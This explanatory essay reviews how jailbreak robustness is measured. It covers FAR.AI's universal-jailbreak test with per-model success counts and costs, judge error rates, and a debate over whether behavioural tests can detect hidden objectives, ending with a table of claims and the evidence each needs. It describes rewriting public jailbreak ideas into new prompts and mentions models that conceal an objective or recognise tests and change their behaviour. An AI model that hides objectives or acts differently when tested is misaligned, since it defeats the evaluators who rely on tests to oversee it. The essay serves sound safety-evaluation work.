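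These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each risk area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 new requests, and those that passed that stage on the full 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

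| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection. This is convincing because the techniques are mostly public, which makes the test realistic, and two other models resisted every combination, which shows that effective defences exist. A developer could still object that stronger safeguards would block too many harmless requests. The ranking doesn't measure this, because all 360 of its test requests are harmful.

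A pass supports a much weaker conclusion. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the share of all combinations that are. With 100 million possible combinations, there could still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert combinations make that many less plausible, but they can't lower the bound because they aren't a random sample.

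FAR.AI uses the same rule to estimate a minimum cost for models on which it found nothing. If a universal jailbreak exists in a given risk area, an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably need to spend at least $14,200 to find it. Grok 4.5 has the same minimum for biology, where random search also found nothing. The figure thus reflects the size of the test and doesn't show that the three results are equally strong in other respects.

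Errors by the judge also make a pass less certain than a failure. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. A few false alarms can't explain hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but the judge could have missed some on the models that passed.

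Jailbreak prompts tend to stop working once they are public. For FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues usually took the idea behind a public prompt and wrote a new version. They then sent the same combinations to every model and changed nothing in response to the answers, so the test is fixed, but its prompts are newer than those in most stored collections. A company that replays only the original public prompts could get a perfect score with a model that fails FAR.AI's standard.

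The standard leaves out adaptive attacks because they would cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could make the standard a condition of public procurement. That would be sensible, provided that a pass only allows a supplier to stay in the competition and doesn't replace further testing.

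### The dispute over behavioural evidence

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) think regulators already expect too much from tests of this kind. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the model access that its evidence seems to require with the access independent testers can usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap".

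For example, Seth and Sankarapu argue that California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, involves claims about catastrophic capabilities that would require access to a model's internals to verify. Outside testers mostly see only the model's answers. Assigning these levels takes a good deal of judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text, so the list illustrates the problem better than it measures it.

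Their second concept is "fragile assurance". A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence isn't of a kind that can support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. If the customer-assistant company says that 500 stored attacks failed on a certain date, and lets an auditor rerun them, the claim isn't fragile. If it concludes from the same evidence that the assistant resists jailbreaks, that claim is fragile because the evidence covers only attacks that the company already knew.

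Seth and Sankarapu are mainly concerned with hidden properties, such as a concealed objective. A model that hides such an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model without one, so a tester who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, including claims about "specified robustness".

Kaur responds to critics of benchmarks in general and doesn't mention Seth and Sankarapu. She agrees with many of the criticisms but rejects the conclusion that benchmarks are nearly worthless. In her view, a clean result is strong evidence about common failures. Suppose a tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After a clean run on 520 independent prompts, the tester should be about 93% confident in the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the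 same result raises confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to about 56%.

Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a run with a single failure. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean run carries about 1.4 times as much evidence. Kaur notes that both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. She also notes that a reproduced failure proves the model can produce the harmful answer, which no clean run can disprove. This matters more for security, since an attacker who has found one reliable jailbreak can keep using it.

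The two papers differ very little on ordinary jailbreak corpora. By either paper's reasoning, a clean run would support a carefully worded claim about the tested attacks but would not prove that a rare catastrophe can't happen. Kaur calculates that when a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean run on 100,000 prompts can't even halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half that rate.

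They disagree mainly about what should fill the gap. Kaur puts more weight on better testing, because a skilled attacker who usually breaks weak systems and rarely breaks strong ones can provide as much evidence as thousands of stored prompts. Seth and Sankarapu think no amount of testing from the outside can rule out a hidden property. They want evidence from inside the model, such as classifiers that read its internal activity and experiments that alter parts of that activity to see which parts control refusals. They admit these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

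Kaur's formula can't be used to choose between them. It compares how often a test exposes an unsafe model with how often it wrongly flags a safe one. If the unsafe model hides its behaviour perfectly, the two rates are equal, and a clean result is no evidence that the model is safe, however many prompts the tester sends. Experiments are needed to find out how often models recognise a test and change their behaviour, which Kaur treats as a serious risk to her method.

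Kaur's approach is more useful for the customer assistant, because the company mainly fears that an outsider will trick the assistant into disclosing an address, and an address in an answer is easy to see. Seth and Sankarapu's objection would matter if the company cited its replay as evidence that the underlying model has no hidden objectives.

### Which claims a replay supports

The company can use the following list to check whether its evidence supports the claim it wants to make. The claims are ordered roughly from least to most ambitious, and a replay alone supports only the first.

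| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These cases still pass. | None beyond a complete record of the replay and a check of the judge |
| The change hasn't made the assistant noticeably worse on this corpus. | A paired comparison with the old version, and enough prompts and attempts to detect a drop that would matter |
| The safeguards are what stops these attacks. | A run on a copy without the safeguards, in which the attacks work |
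| Fewer than a stated share of attacks of this kind work. | Unseen attacks drawn at random from a defined group, with a bound that allows for similar prompts |
| The repairs cover more than the stored wording. | Held-out rewordings that the engineers haven't seen |
| The assistant resists common public techniques. | New combinations of those techniques, including some chosen by an expert |
| The assistant withstands a skilled attacker with a stated amount of time and money. | Several independent adaptive attacks, and proof that the same attackers can break a weaker system |
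| Successful attacks are rare in real use. | Monitoring of live conversations, with an estimate of how many successes it misses |
| The assistant is secure against jailbreaks. | No available test is enough; the company can only give reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable |

Customers often care about claims that involve skilled attackers. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a system with a known weakness (a positive control) to check that testers found nothing because the assistant is strong rather than because the testers are weak. The company could use an old version of the assistant that disclosed addresses. A copy with every safeguard removed would be too easy, because success against it wouldn't show that the testers can find a subtle fault.

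The testers should also try a system that the company has good reason to consider safe. Suppose they break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If the company thought the assistant was equally likely to be weak or strong, one failed attack lowers the chance that it is weak from 50% to 10%. If the testers instead break 85% of strong systems, the chance falls only to 40%. Kaur's numbers are illustrative, and the rate for strong systems would be especially hard to estimate because a company can rarely be sure that any system is strong.

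A tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one attack, not 100 independent trials. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different person. Jain and colleagues' results support using different attackers. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single attacking model found 24 distinct successful inputs, while all three together found 53 in three times as many contests.

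After a clean replay, the company could truthfully tell a customer: "None of our 500 stored attacks, including 100 that our engineers had not seen, worked on the current version. This replay covered only English, and an attacker who adapts to the assistant's answers may do better." Saying that the assistant "passed all jailbreak tests" would also be true if the company had run no other tests, but many customers would take it to mean that the assistant is secure.
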